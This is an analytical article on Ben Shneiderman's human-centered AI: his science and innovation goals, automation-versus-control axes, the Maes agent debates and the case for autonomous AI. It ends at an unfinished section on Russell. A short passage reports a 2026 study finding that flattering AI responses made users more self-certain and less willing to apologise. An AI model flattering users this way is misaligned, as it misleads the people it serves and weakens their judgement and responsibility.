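# Ben Shneiderman on the science goal and the innovation goal of AI

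## The two goals and where the distinction comes from

Ben Shneiderman (born 1947) is an American computer scientist and one of the founders of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. In 1982 and 1983 he set out the principles of direct manipulation, a style of interface that keeps the things a person is working on visible on the screen. The person acts on them by pointing and dragging instead of typing commands, in quick steps that are easy to undo. A familiar example is dragging a file to a trash can icon. In 1983 Shneiderman founded the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, and he directed the laboratory until 2000.

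Later in his career, Shneiderman turned to artificial intelligence. He calls his programme human-centered AI, meaning AI that amplifies people's abilities and leaves them in control. Much of it rests on his view that AI researchers pursue two different goals. He thinks designers run into problems when they apply the assumptions of one goal to work on the other.

### The definitions and their names

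Shneiderman set out the two goals in a 2020 paper for *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, *Design Lessons from AI's Two Grand Goals*. The emulation goal was to understand human abilities and build computers that match or exceed them. The application goal was to use AI methods to build products and services that many people would use. By 2021 he was calling them the science and innovation goals. He kept those names in *Science and Innovation Goals* (2022), chapter 12 of his book *Human-Centered AI*, where he adds that some people would call the innovation goal the engineering goal. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an overview page on his laboratory's website, describes emulation as "AI science" and application as "AI engineering".

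The content of the goals changed slightly along with their names. In 2020 the science goal was about understanding people. In the book, Shneiderman includes understanding "computational agents" as well as human perception, thought and movement. Read literally, that includes research on how software makes decisions, regardless of whether people decide the same way. "Emulation" would have been a poor name for such work. The purpose is still to build computers that do tasks as well as people or better, so the science goal is not knowledge for its own sake.

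The change to the innovation goal matters more for his argument. In the 2020 wording, developers apply AI methods, but in the 2022 wording they apply the methods of human-centered AI, Shneiderman's own programme. Under the 2022 wording, a company with a hugely popular autonomous product might not be pursuing the innovation goal at all, and the thesis that human control serves that goal best would be true more or less by definition. The thesis is interesting only under the 2020 wording, where the aim is a widely used product and the choice of methods is left open.

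A 2021 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, also titled *Human-Centered AI*, shows how different the resulting designs can be. Shneiderman writes that to help an older person clear the dishes after dinner, conventional AI might lead toward a home robot that clears the table and fills an ordinary dishwasher. He would rather build a small dishwasher into the table or beside it, so that the person can slide the plates in and have them ready for the next meal. The robot suits the science goal because it has to distinguish a glass from a bowl, grip it without breaking it and find its way to the kitchen. These are good research problems, and even a robot that failed at all of them would teach its builders something. Building the small dishwasher would teach them little about human abilities, but it would let the person keep doing the job, and Shneiderman thinks the robot would erode that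 agency. Which design is better depends on what its builder wants from it, and by his general argument it would be a mistake to sell the robot to households for the reasons that make it good research.

### What each community assumes

Shneiderman gives his fullest account of the two working cultures in the same *Issues in Science and Technology* essay. He writes there about "the AI community" and the human-centered AI community rather than the two goals, but the pairs roughly correspond. He describes the AI community as hoping to match or exceed human intelligence on well-defined tasks, which is close to his definition of the science goal. He addresses the metaphors more directly in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas* (Shneiderman, 2020), where he asks designers to picture tool-like appliances and machines that a person operates from a distance instead of intelligent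 autonomous teammates.

| | Science goal | Innovation goal |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors | Intelligent agent, teammate, social robot | Powerful tool, appliance, remotely operated device |
| Working methods | Algorithms and statistical learning, with efficiency as the measure | Observation of users, usability studies, design that starts from users' needs |
| Test settings | The laboratory, with well-defined tasks | The places where people do their own work, sometimes for weeks |
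| Responsibility | The machine should run reliably without human oversight | People answer for the outcome, so they must be able to anticipate what the machine will do |

The two columns are extremes, and some of Shneiderman's own examples fall between them. In the essay, for example, he calls voice interfaces the one human-like technology that has succeeded as a consumer product, and speech recognition came out of decades of laboratory work on a human ability.

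Shneiderman states his criticism in a milder and a stronger form. On the overview page, he gives the milder one, that both goals are valuable and problems arise only when designers apply the lessons of the science goal to innovation work. When *The New York Times* profiled him in 2020, he objected to being labeled an AI critic. He told his university's Institute for Systems Research, in *Shneiderman's human-computer interaction advocacy profiled in The New York Times*, that he was "really an advocate of HCI and visualization". But in *What alchemy and astrology can teach artificial intelligence researchers*, Shneiderman (2019) had already written that "tempting dreams" of human-like, independent machines had distracted many researchers from the real progress. In the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay, he says that both approaches to design have value but calls the one that starts from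 machine autonomy dangerous for people, societies and the environment. A reader can accept that product designers misapply the science goal without accepting that the goal itself wastes talent or puts anyone at risk.

Shneiderman's preference for the innovation goal is easy to see. His 2022 *Scientific American* article, *Artificial Intelligence Needs Both Pragmatists and Blue-Sky Visionaries*, draws a similar distinction. The title is even-handed, but in the text the visionaries invoke "utopian fantasies" while the pragmatists fix biased and flawed systems. The reviewer in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022), a favorable review of *Human-Centered AI*, also saw an overall preference for the innovation goal. The evidence was the four pairs of design metaphors that follow chapter 12, where Shneiderman favors one metaphor in each pair.

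### Rationalism and empiricism

In his *Issues in Science and Technology* essay, Shneiderman traces the two cultures back to Aristotle and Leonardo da Vinci. He uses "rationalists" for people who trust logic, formal methods and firm boundaries between categories, and who can work without leaving the lab. Empiricists observe the world and expect to revise their beliefs as a result. Da Vinci, for example, worked out principles of fluid flow by watching birds fly and water run around obstacles. Among modern statisticians, Shneiderman counts Ronald Fisher as a rationalist who held so rigidly to his statistics that he rejected early data on the risks of smoking. He counts John Tukey as an empiricist because Tukey wanted analysts to plot their data so that errors and surprises would show. On this account, AI descends from the rationalists and human-computer interaction from the empiricists. Shneiderman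 had already paired them this way in the slides for a 2019 Stanford talk, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Designing Next Generation User Experiences*.

A designer who believes that the right algorithm can do a task perfectly will see human oversight as a sign that the system is unfinished. Shneiderman sees this attitude even in the popular demand for a "human in the loop", which he thinks often implies a grudging acceptance of control panels. An empiricist expects unforeseen failures and wants a person in a position to catch them. Shneiderman cites Google Flu Trends as a warning. It began in 2008 and tried to predict flu outbreaks from Google searches. It worked for a while, but then people began searching in new ways, Google revised its search algorithms, the predictions went wrong and the company shut the project down.

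This contrast is loose as history of philosophy. Aristotle spent years observing animals, and Fisher made his name designing agricultural experiments. Machine learning appears closer to empiricism than to Descartes, since it extracts patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Shneiderman knows that today's AI is data-driven, but he keeps it on the rationalist side because he thinks its practitioners trust statistical methods to suffice without experts who understand what causes what. The contrast that matters for his argument is narrower, between designers who study the people who will use the system and those who study only the system.

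That question comes out of his own career. As an undergraduate in mathematics and physics, he was by his own description a rationalist, and he wrote enthusiastically about AI. Then he taught data processing at a community college and watched students struggle with things that seemed obvious to him. His doctorate, on optimizing data structures for databases, was still in the older style. He changed direction at Indiana University, where he surprised his computer science colleagues by teaming up with Richard Mayer, a young psychologist who trained him in experiments on human subjects.

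Flowcharts had been standard in programming since the 1940s. In 1977 Shneiderman and his colleagues published controlled experiments testing whether detailed flowcharts helped people write, understand or modify programs. They chose problems that should have favoured the flowchart groups, but found no statistically significant difference. Shneiderman later added long case studies of people doing their ordinary work. He also kept using controlled experiments, which he classes as a rationalist method, so he too belongs somewhere between the extremes.

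### Automation and control as separate axes

Shneiderman thinks a flawed diagram leads people to infer that if the science goal succeeds completely and a machine can do the whole task, the person has nothing left to control. The diagram is a scale with ten levels of automation, which the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help and the person decides everything. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the machine goes ahead. At level 7 the machine acts and then reports. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. On this scale, more automation always means less human control.

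Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy*, calls the scale "mind-limiting" and blames it for the six levels that the car industry uses to grade self-driving. He reports that Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the levels, and admits that his own textbook repeated the one-dimensional view. The Stanford slides show that the textbook moved from "balancing" automation and human control in the first edition (1986) to ensuring human control while increasing automation in the sixth (2016).

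His replacement has two axes, automation and human control, each running from low to high. A designer should usually aim for high levels of both.

The phone camera is his best example of extensive automation that leaves the user in control. The screen previews the picture and updates as the user moves or zooms, while the software sets the aperture and focus, steadies the image against shaking hands and adjusts for difficult light. The user chooses the framing, the mode and the moment, and can adjust brightness or crop the picture afterwards. If the automatic focus settles on a bush instead of the person behind it, a user who knows how can correct it by touching the person on the screen.

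Taking a photograph involves several jobs, and for each one the old trade-off between automation and control mostly holds. While the software sets the focus, the user does not, though the user can take that job back by tapping the screen. People gain control over the photograph as a whole because the software does jobs that most of them never wanted, and because the preview shows them the result before they take the picture. This is good design, but it depends on a task that divides neatly and a person who has time to check the preview.

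Shneiderman allows exceptions to the goal of combining high human control with high automation. An airbag must inflate faster than anyone could decide to inflate it, so the computer should have full control. He puts anti-lock brakes and pacemakers in the same category, and he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use, since nobody can step in when these devices fail. Piano playing calls for high human control and little automation, because the point is to play, and a machine that took over the difficult passages would spoil it. Clocks and mousetraps involve little of either.

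A hospital morphine device can fall in any of the four corners, depending on its design. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A pump that set the dose from body sensors would be more automated, but the sensors do not measure the pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient control the doses, with a lockout of typically six to ten minutes between them to prevent an overdose. For high automation and high control, Shneiderman proposes a trigger combined with software that calculates a safe dose for that patient and disease, explanations of why the limits exist, and a control center where hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps.

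The lockout exists because people can have too much control as well as too little. Aircraft designers likewise prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear gauge registers that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation. Its designers were so sure of an automatic flight-control system that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

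These placements on the chart are all judgements, because Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do. Without them, two designers who disagree about where a product sits have no way to settle it. *Human-Centered AI, an important new book by Ben Shneiderman* (2022), an admiring review on Ron Baecker's website, raises the harder problem that in high-stakes uses such as self-driving cars, care of the elderly and autonomous weapons, there may be no time for human control, or people may decide that there is none. The framework has a region for such machines but offers only testing and monitoring there, and Shneiderman has been inconsistent about what belongs in it. In the 2020 paper he put defensive weapons alongside airbags, as systems that leave no time for a person to intervene. A year later, in the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay, he wrote that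 no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong.

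## Why Shneiderman rejects human-like and autonomous machines as design aims

In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), the American historian Lewis Mumford used the term "obstacle of animism" for inventors' tendency to begin by copying the person or animal that already does a task. He thought the copy was usually the least effective kind of machine. Useful machines came later, once inventors had separated the task from the body that used to do it. Wheels, for example, carry heavy loads over long distances better than legs do, and aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

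Shneiderman took up Mumford's point in *Design Lessons from AI's Two Grand Goals*, the 2020 paper that introduced his two goals. He uses laundry as an example. An inventor who copied a person would build a robot to scrub clothes at a washboard. A washing machine cleans them in a drum, without hands or eyes, and the owner still chooses the program and decides when to start it.

The argument holds even if engineers could perfect the robot. They would have to solve hard problems of balance, grip and vision that washing clothes doesn't otherwise pose, and the robot would still wash a shirt slowly. They would also neglect what machines do better than people, such as spinning a heavy load for an hour. A human shape encourages the owner to expect human judgement, which the machine lacks.

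Laundry suits this argument well, though, because washing is easy to separate from the tasks around it. Nobody has found an equally simple machine for folding the shirts and carrying them upstairs. Mumford's history shows that copying the body is often a bad first idea, but designers still have to work out what suits each new task.

### Four choices for designers

Shneiderman applies this reasoning to four choices that designers face, each of which has a chapter in his 2022 book. For each choice, he also looks for a compromise: a product that uses results of the science goal internally while its user keeps clear control.

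The oldest of the four is the choice between an intelligent agent and a supertool, Shneiderman's word for software that uses powerful AI but is still directed by the user. In early 1997 he debated it in public with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted a software agent that "can take initiative because it knows what your interests are", as he recalls in his 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*. He wanted software that users understood and controlled. Even an accurate agent makes the choice for its user, and the user may not see why it makes a mistake. A navigation app is a good compromise. It uses sophisticated software to find the fastest way through traffic, but it shows the times for several routes and the driver picks one. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) gives another example from his book, a music recommender that infers what listeners might like and has sliders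 they can use to correct it.

He also asks designers to build tele-bots, machines that people operate at a distance, instead of picturing machines as teammates. His standard example is the da Vinci surgical system, in which the surgeon uses controls to move instruments inside the patient. As a compromise, software can steady and scale down the surgeon's hand movements while the surgeon decides where to cut.

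Shneiderman prefers the tele-bot to a machine designed as a colleague for two reasons. First, only people can be responsible for what happens, so a machine cannot share the blame as a colleague would. Second, computers have different strengths from people, including huge databases and sensors that detect things no person can. A designer who tries to imitate a human colleague may neglect these strengths.

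Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who has promoted the teammate metaphor, agreed with Shneiderman that the AI of the time lacked any teammate-like qualities, but asked whether teaming might become possible or desirable later. He later summarized their exchange in *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"*. His argument that people and machines have different strengths is open to her objection because it depends partly on what machines can do. His argument that people are responsible for what machines do avoids the objection, but it doesn't show that machines can't be teammates. A police officer, for example, is responsible for what a police dog does and still works with the dog as a partner.

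The third choice is between an autonomous system and a control center, where people watch the machines, see what is about to happen and can step in. NASA's Mars rovers combine the two. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover must avoid some rocks by itself, but staff on Earth decide where it goes. For roads, Shneiderman would start with collision avoidance and better controls for the driver. After that he wants cars that communicate with each other and highway management centers that borrow from air traffic control. He also wants the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.

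He relies most on sales when discussing the last choice, between a social robot and an active appliance. An active appliance senses and acts but has no human form or personality. In the 2020 paper he recalls Postal Buddy, a self-service kiosk for the US Postal Service. The plan was for 10,000 kiosks, but the service tried only 183. He also cites Pepper, a humanoid robot from the Japanese company SoftBank, which had sold about 15,000 units by 2020. Cash machines, by contrast, became common without looking like bank tellers. A smart speaker is partly a compromise, since it recognizes speech and answers in a human voice but has a plain case with no face.

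These sales figures are weak evidence about human-likeness. A kiosk can fail because people don't need it or because it costs too much, and there was no otherwise identical kiosk without the friendly persona to compare Postal Buddy with. Pepper sold poorly compared with a household appliance, but 15,000 is a large number for a humanoid robot. According to HFES, Shneiderman's own book acknowledges that social robots have value as entertainment and might provide companionship for older people.

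### Three claims of different strength

Most of this is advice for product designers. Shneiderman also makes a wider criticism of AI research, in three versions of differing strength, and evidence for one version does not necessarily support the others.

Shneiderman's mildest claim is that both goals are valuable but designers should not mix them up. It goes back to the 2020 paper, where he says that researchers on each goal can fruitfully follow their own path. His September 2022 article for Scientific American is similar in spirit, but there he wants to combine the work of the "blue-sky" visionaries with that of the "muddy-boots" pragmatists. The two positions are compatible if researchers share results and warnings while keeping their assumptions separate. In the article, however, it is mostly the visionaries who learn from the pragmatists.

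Two failed predictions help explain why Shneiderman thinks AI visionaries have lessons to learn. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Shneiderman expected deep learning to become another tool for radiologists, like the mammogram. Both forecasts were wrong about the date, which is a good reason to distrust confident timetables but does not show that the aim is unreachable.

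His second claim is that dreams of human-like, independent machines distract researchers from better work. He made it before the 2020 paper, in the February 2019 essay that compares AI with alchemy and astrology. Alchemists sought gold, a cure for all diseases and immortality, and Shneiderman argues that charlatans among them may have won money from princes that would have done more good in chemistry. Astrologers also had royal support, which may have slowed the people whose methods led to astronomy. His modern examples include Honda's Asimo robot, the animated newsreader Ananova and Sophia, a robot that received Saudi citizenship. They drew a lot of publicity, but he saw little commercial future for them.

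Shneiderman's comparison with alchemy is a weaker criticism of ambitious AI research than it sounds. By his own account, alchemists gradually became more systematic, and their work led toward the chemistry of Lavoisier and Priestley. Isaac Newton, whom he names as an alchemist, also made important discoveries in astronomy. A defender of ambitious AI research could accept the comparison and still argue for continued funding. To show that the dreams were a distraction, Shneiderman would have to show that the same money and people would have achieved more elsewhere. He concedes, by writing "may have" and "possibly", that he has not shown this even for the alchemists.

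Shneiderman makes his strongest claim in the 2021 essay, where he calls it dangerous to start a design from machine autonomy and denies that a machine acting on its own could surpass or replace people in any "meaningful" sense, whether in intelligence, creativity or responsibility. He had already called the pursuit of advanced autonomy dangerous in 2019, so his position did not simply harden over time. His claim about what machines can never do is harder to assess, because it depends so much on the word "meaningful". If real intelligence requires human curiosity and a sense of responsibility, machines fall short by definition, however well they perform. If intelligence means the ability to solve problems, the claim is a prediction, which he based on the failings of machine learning in 2021, such as its poor handling of situations unlike its training data. Responsibility is a separate matter,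 because society could go on holding people responsible for machines that outperformed them at everything.

Shneiderman's position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, depends on which of these claims a reader treats as central. He lists AGI under the science goal, so on the mildest claim it is a legitimate research aim but a bad model for products. On the second, it is a distraction, and in 2019 he dismissed hopes for machines superior to humans in every way as "counterproductive wishful thinking and B-level science fiction". The third implies that a machine could never match people in the sense that matters.

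In the 2020 paper, Shneiderman suggests that more emphasis on human-centered AI could reduce AI's threats to humanity's survival, because people are less likely to lose control of a machine they can understand, predict and stop. The Next Web describes a weaker aim, reducing *fears* of existential threats. Even the stronger version protects people only from machines whose builders follow the advice, and a company that wants an autonomous system can ignore it. A supertool also makes a malicious person more capable, and Shneiderman admitted in 2023 that giving people superpowers can lead to malicious uses.

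In 2020 the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff described Shneiderman as arguing that the quest for fully automated robots is misguided and perhaps even dangerous. Shneiderman said that the article "presents my position well", according to the University of Maryland's *Shneiderman Proposes Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He objected only to the label "critic", because he prefers "to take positive positions with fresh visions". His objection fits the mildest of his claims, but it is not entirely convincing, because he has also compared a research program to alchemy, which is criticism whatever he offers in its place.

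### What failed products and fatal accidents prove

Shneiderman's evidence against human-like machines is largely commercial. When a robot fails to sell, its maker learns something about the product, but the research behind it may still have been worthwhile. Shneiderman himself warns against mixing up the two goals, and a researcher who judges the science goal by sales does so, because sales are a test for the innovation goal.

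His successful examples support the same objection. In the 2019 essay he praises phones for their speech recognition, face recognition and automated translation. All three came out of efforts to make computers do things that people do, which is the science goal. Similarly, the robot maker Boston Dynamics has spent years on humanoid robots and also sells Stretch, a box-moving machine that doesn't look human. A compromise design depends on someone having done the science first. This counts against the claim that the dreams were a distraction, but not against the mildest claim, since the phone maker still had to turn speech recognition into something people could use.

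Shneiderman's evidence that autonomy is dangerous comes mainly from accidents, the most serious being the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In the Lion Air crash of October 2018, a sensor failed and an automatic system pushed the plane's nose down. The pilots could not work out how to override it. Shneiderman lists the crashes among the consequences of an "autonomy-first" approach.

But the Boeing system does not meet the definition of autonomy that he quotes in the 2020 paper. The definition comes from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense. The board calls a system automated if it follows prescriptive rules without deviation. An autonomous system has to put together possible courses of action by itself and choose among them to reach a goal. The Boeing system had no alternatives to choose among. It had one rule, to push the nose down when its sensor showed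 the nose too high, and it followed that rule on a false reading.

The crashes are still strong evidence that people need to know what an automatic system does and how to stop it, as Shneiderman also argues. But they cannot show that machines become dangerous when they choose their own course of action. He could reply that if one fixed rule baffled trained pilots, a machine that made its own plans would baffle them more. This is plausible, but it goes beyond what happened in the crashes. An engineer could draw the opposite lesson, that a system better able to interpret its situation might have detected that the reading made no sense.

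His other cases are similarly mixed. In the 2010 "flash crash", the stock market lost $1 trillion in 36 minutes. Trading programs can do such damage while following their rules exactly, because they react to one another faster than anyone can intervene. Poorly designed medical devices have delivered fatal doses, which again requires only a bad rule or a confusing control. The hidden biases he fears in mortgage and parole decisions can do harm even when an official approves every case.

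The fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 comes closer to supporting Shneiderman's case. The car's software failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky, a failure of machine perception in an unexpected situation. But Tesla's system required the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over, and the driver could have braked but did not. The crash is therefore evidence against careless automation, but also against the assumption that a person with the authority to intervene will do so in time. Shneiderman recommends better interfaces and detailed records of what the system did. The National Transportation Safety Board also called for such records after the crash, and they would help prevent another accident whether the machine was automated or autonomous.

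None of these cases includes a count of the accidents that automation prevented, so they can show that a particular design was bad, but not that a more automated world is more dangerous overall.

### Chatbots and agents since 2023

ChatGPT was a hard case for Shneiderman because it converses like a person and has hundreds of millions of users. In spring 2023 he called it impressive "as a supertool to amplify human performance". He wanted stronger protections against fabrications and abusive language, and he thought better interfaces would help users get what they wanted. He also sided with those who wanted to pause the dissemination of such systems while continuing to develop them, which is close to his mildest claim.

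In the same text, Shneiderman comments indirectly on AGI by expressing enthusiasm for *How AI Fails Us*, a paper that calls AGI "poorly defined" and faults existing AI for emphasizing autonomy, centralization and competition with humans. It presents collaborative projects such as Wikipedia and open-source software as alternatives.

In a lecture in Washington on June 28, 2024, Shneiderman said it was a mistake for generative AI systems to refer to themselves as "I", because designers should make them come across as tools, according to the minutes in PSW Science's *The 2,499th Meeting of the Society* (2024). He also warned about fake images and voices, surveillance, cybercrime and damage to democracy. When an audience member said that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and asked when it might destroy humanity, he disagreed with the premise. He recognized three real threats, which were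 malicious actors, biased training data and flawed software, and did not separately list AI that pursues its own aims.

A viewer also asked that evening about people providing the goals and AI handling the details, and Shneiderman objected. In digital photography, he said, the person handles the details and can always override the AI's choices. But by his own account, the camera's software sets the focus and aperture, which are details. NASA's staff don't steer every turn of a rover's wheels either. In these examples, he seems to be defending the power to see and override what the machine does, which is compatible with delegating a great deal to it.

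By 2026 delegation was again central to the field, now under the name of AI agents. UIST, a conference on user interfaces, announced a keynote debate between Maes and Shneiderman for its 2026 meeting in Detroit, almost thirty years after their first. In March he had already given a keynote on agents and search at CHIIR, a conference on how people look for information. Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, reports writing beforehand to the information scientist Chirag Shah that people have goals and intentions, while any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He blamed the word "agent" for raising computers to the level of humans and causing many misconceptions about them.

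Shah agreed about what the machines are, but thought that "just a tool" might understate the practical stakes. He replied that a hammer does not change what its users believe they know or weaken their motivation to learn. In his view, AI systems do both because companies deploy them as if they had agency, so he preferred the word "supertool." Shneiderman's note contains some support for this worry. He singles out a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that people who received flattering AI responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair a relationship. If AI tools make users less willing to take responsibility, that is a problem for Shneiderman's philosophy, which relies on users to do so.

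Shneiderman proposed a control panel for chatbots. He said ChatGPT had 25 built-in styles, but most users did not know about them and so were unlikely to ask for one. His redesign would display some of the available goals, styles, tones and formats next to the box where users type their requests. People find it easier to recognize an option on a screen than to remember that it exists. The design would also remove the suggestion that users are talking to a human-like agent. He modeled it on websites for booking restaurants, flights and hotels, where AI can suggest defaults that customers can change.

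On those sites a customer makes a choice and sees the result almost at once. Ryen White, whose article on search agents Shneiderman had discussed in the keynote, wrote to him afterwards that questions of control were especially interesting now that AI was beginning to handle "long-running, complex tasks". A panel can help a user specify the task, but an agent that works on it for hours will face choices that nobody thought to include, and the user may not be watching when it does.

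## The case for human-level and autonomous AI

Many AI researchers want machines that can make such choices well without asking anyone. They have different reasons, and Shneiderman's objections are much stronger against some of those reasons than against others.

### Building a mind to understand one

The oldest reason for pursuing human-level AI is scientific. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described an "imitation game", in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wrote that anyone who tries to imitate an adult mind is "bound to think a good deal" about how it came to be that way. He suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter would alter its structure and try again, a process he compared to evolution. Each attempt would test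 a guess about how much of a mind must be present at birth. Turing's guess was very little, and he compared a child's brain to a new notebook.

Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-person study at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* starts from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". On this view, a program can serve as a theory of a mental ability. For example, a psychologist can write her theory of how people form concepts as a program, and if the program doesn't form any, her theory is missing something.

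Shneiderman's mildest claim doesn't require him to answer the case for human-level and autonomous AI, because he accepts the science goal as legitimate research. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a set of excerpts from their debates, he insists that "people are not machines and machines are not people", but he concludes only that conversation between people is a poor model for user interfaces.

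Shneiderman's complaints about fake humans also don't apply to what Turing proposed. Gonçalves (2025) points out in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Turing wanted a machine that had learned to converse, and considered it cheating to rig its education to produce the intended result. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, did not learn; its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, gave it scripted prompts to see whether people would credit a simple program with intelligence. Sophia, the robot with Saudi citizenship, seems closer to ELIZA than to what Turing proposed.

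### One system for many needs

The laboratories that pursue AGI also have a practical reason. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform "humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems appeal partly because they could meet needs no designer had thought of. Shneiderman's approach requires someone to study a group of users, build for them and test the result. That is worth doing for surgeons, but nobody will do it for a shopkeeper who needs a supplier's letter translated and her stock list sorted that afternoon. A general system could do both tasks.

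In the 1997 debates, Shneiderman wanted designers to specify who their users are and what tasks they have, so that researchers could predict how long people take to learn a system and how many errors they make. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about AGI. It uses "generality debt" for developers' habit of relying on a system's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. It also cites the difficulty of testing a machine under standard operating conditions when its makers advertise it for any environment.

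This is a good reason to distrust claims about how well a general system works, but not a reason to avoid generality. The makers of the first spreadsheets didn't know what people would calculate with them either. But a spreadsheet stays under its user's control. The practical case for general systems therefore doesn't by itself justify autonomous ones, and OpenAI's definition requires both generality and autonomy.

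The definition also measures success by outperforming workers, whereas Shneiderman wants AI to amplify them. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has warned of a "Turing trap", in which machines become better substitutes for workers and the workers lose bargaining power. Gonçalves doubts that amplifying workers is so easy to separate from replacing them. A nineteenth-century knitting frame let its operator produce far more than a craftsman working by hand, but it also put other people out of work, and a supertool could do the same.

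### Delegation

In the debates, Maes argued for agents, by which she meant software that learns a user's habits and interests, keeps up as they change and goes on working while the user does something else. Her argument didn't require an artificial mind or a general system. Her group had tested Kasbah, a marketplace where agents haggled on behalf of users, with 200 people. A user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months before dropping the price.

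Maes thought people would need such help because the Web was huge, disorganized and always changing, and the typical user had changed from a professional to someone who couldn't program a video recorder. She said people have to delegate once their workload passes a certain point. In her position statement for the second debate, published in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she promised "almost anyone" the kind of support staff that only a privileged few enjoyed. She argued that better interfaces would not remove the need, and told the audience that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she wouldn't fix it because she didn't want to bother with cars.

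Shneiderman showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders that plotted their ages against the number of days until a decision on treatment. Some odd lines in it looked like a software bug but turned out to be groups of people brought in on the same day, in one county, for drug possession. He found it hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. The chart is a good argument for letting people see their data, which Maes accepted. She called agents a complement to well-designed screens and wanted users to be able to bypass the agents. But the chart isn't an answer to her point about the engine, that the owner could learn to do the job and still not want to.

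Shneiderman did concede "half a point", accepting that software could adapt itself "below the table", as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. Kasbah goes further, since its agents make deals on their owners' behalf. But the owner still sets the goal and the limits, so it is close to supervisory control, in which people set goals, watch and intervene while machines do the detailed work. Shneiderman recommended something similar when he asked the promoters of agents to show what was happening so that users could supervise.

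The two disagreed more about responsibility, which he called the central issue. He feared that talk of intelligent agents would encourage people to blame the computer. Maes replied that people should take responsibility for their agents, and that she didn't see why the problem was specific to agents. Her position is coherent, because an employer can take responsibility for an assistant's work without watching every step. It is easier to hold when mistakes do little harm, and she said she had chosen applications where that was true, such as suggesting Web pages. Her argument doesn't by itself justify an agent that works for hours with access to a company's accounts.

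At the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and most of his pictures were blurred because it had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman took this as a warning about agents and divided the blame among himself, the photographer and the manufacturer. Yet he later made the camera his standard example of automation that leaves the user in control. People seem to call a device an agent or a tool partly according to which side they are arguing for.

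Henry Lieberman, who built a Web-browsing agent at the same laboratory as Maes, thought interface designers had become too suspicious of AI. Sonntag (2015), in *Intelligent User Interfaces*, reprints the opening of Lieberman's 2009 article. Lieberman granted that companies had released AI products too early. But the first commercial window systems, including the Xerox Star, had also done badly, he argued, and their developers didn't conclude that windows were a bad idea. He also disputed Shneiderman's emphasis on predictability. Few people can predict where a picture will land when they insert it into a Word document, and Lieberman thought reasonable behavior was a better standard for complex software.

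Shneiderman's forecasts support Lieberman's view that a technology can recover from early failures. In 1997 Shneiderman listed defunct products for querying databases in ordinary language and concluded that natural-language interaction had not succeeded. He also didn't believe that speech would become a generally usable tool. By 2021 he counted voice interfaces as a success, and in 2023 he praised ChatGPT. But window systems recovered because designers kept revising them, and Lieberman wanted AI researchers to adopt the user testing that Shneiderman had long recommended.

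### Machines as teammates

Some researchers want to treat the machine as a partner as well as an assistant. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes AI's role as "tool + collaborator". Unlike a washing machine, which someone has to start, an AI system can take the initiative and respond to the user's state. Xu therefore wants designers to treat the person and the machine as one system and judge them by their joint performance. He expects the pair to achieve things that neither could alone.

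Xu considers Shneiderman's worry about losing human oversight valid, and he requires people to keep the leading role and ultimate authority. That condition makes his AI teammate a subordinate, which largely answers the objection that a machine can't share responsibility. Shneiderman's other objection, that the teammate metaphor leads designers to copy people and neglect what machines do differently, is harder to dismiss. Xu's framework uses Mica Endsley's theory of how human operators understand a situation and models the machine's information processing in a similar way. That may help people and machines coordinate, but it is also an example of the copying Shneiderman warns against.

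### Russell and the problem of control

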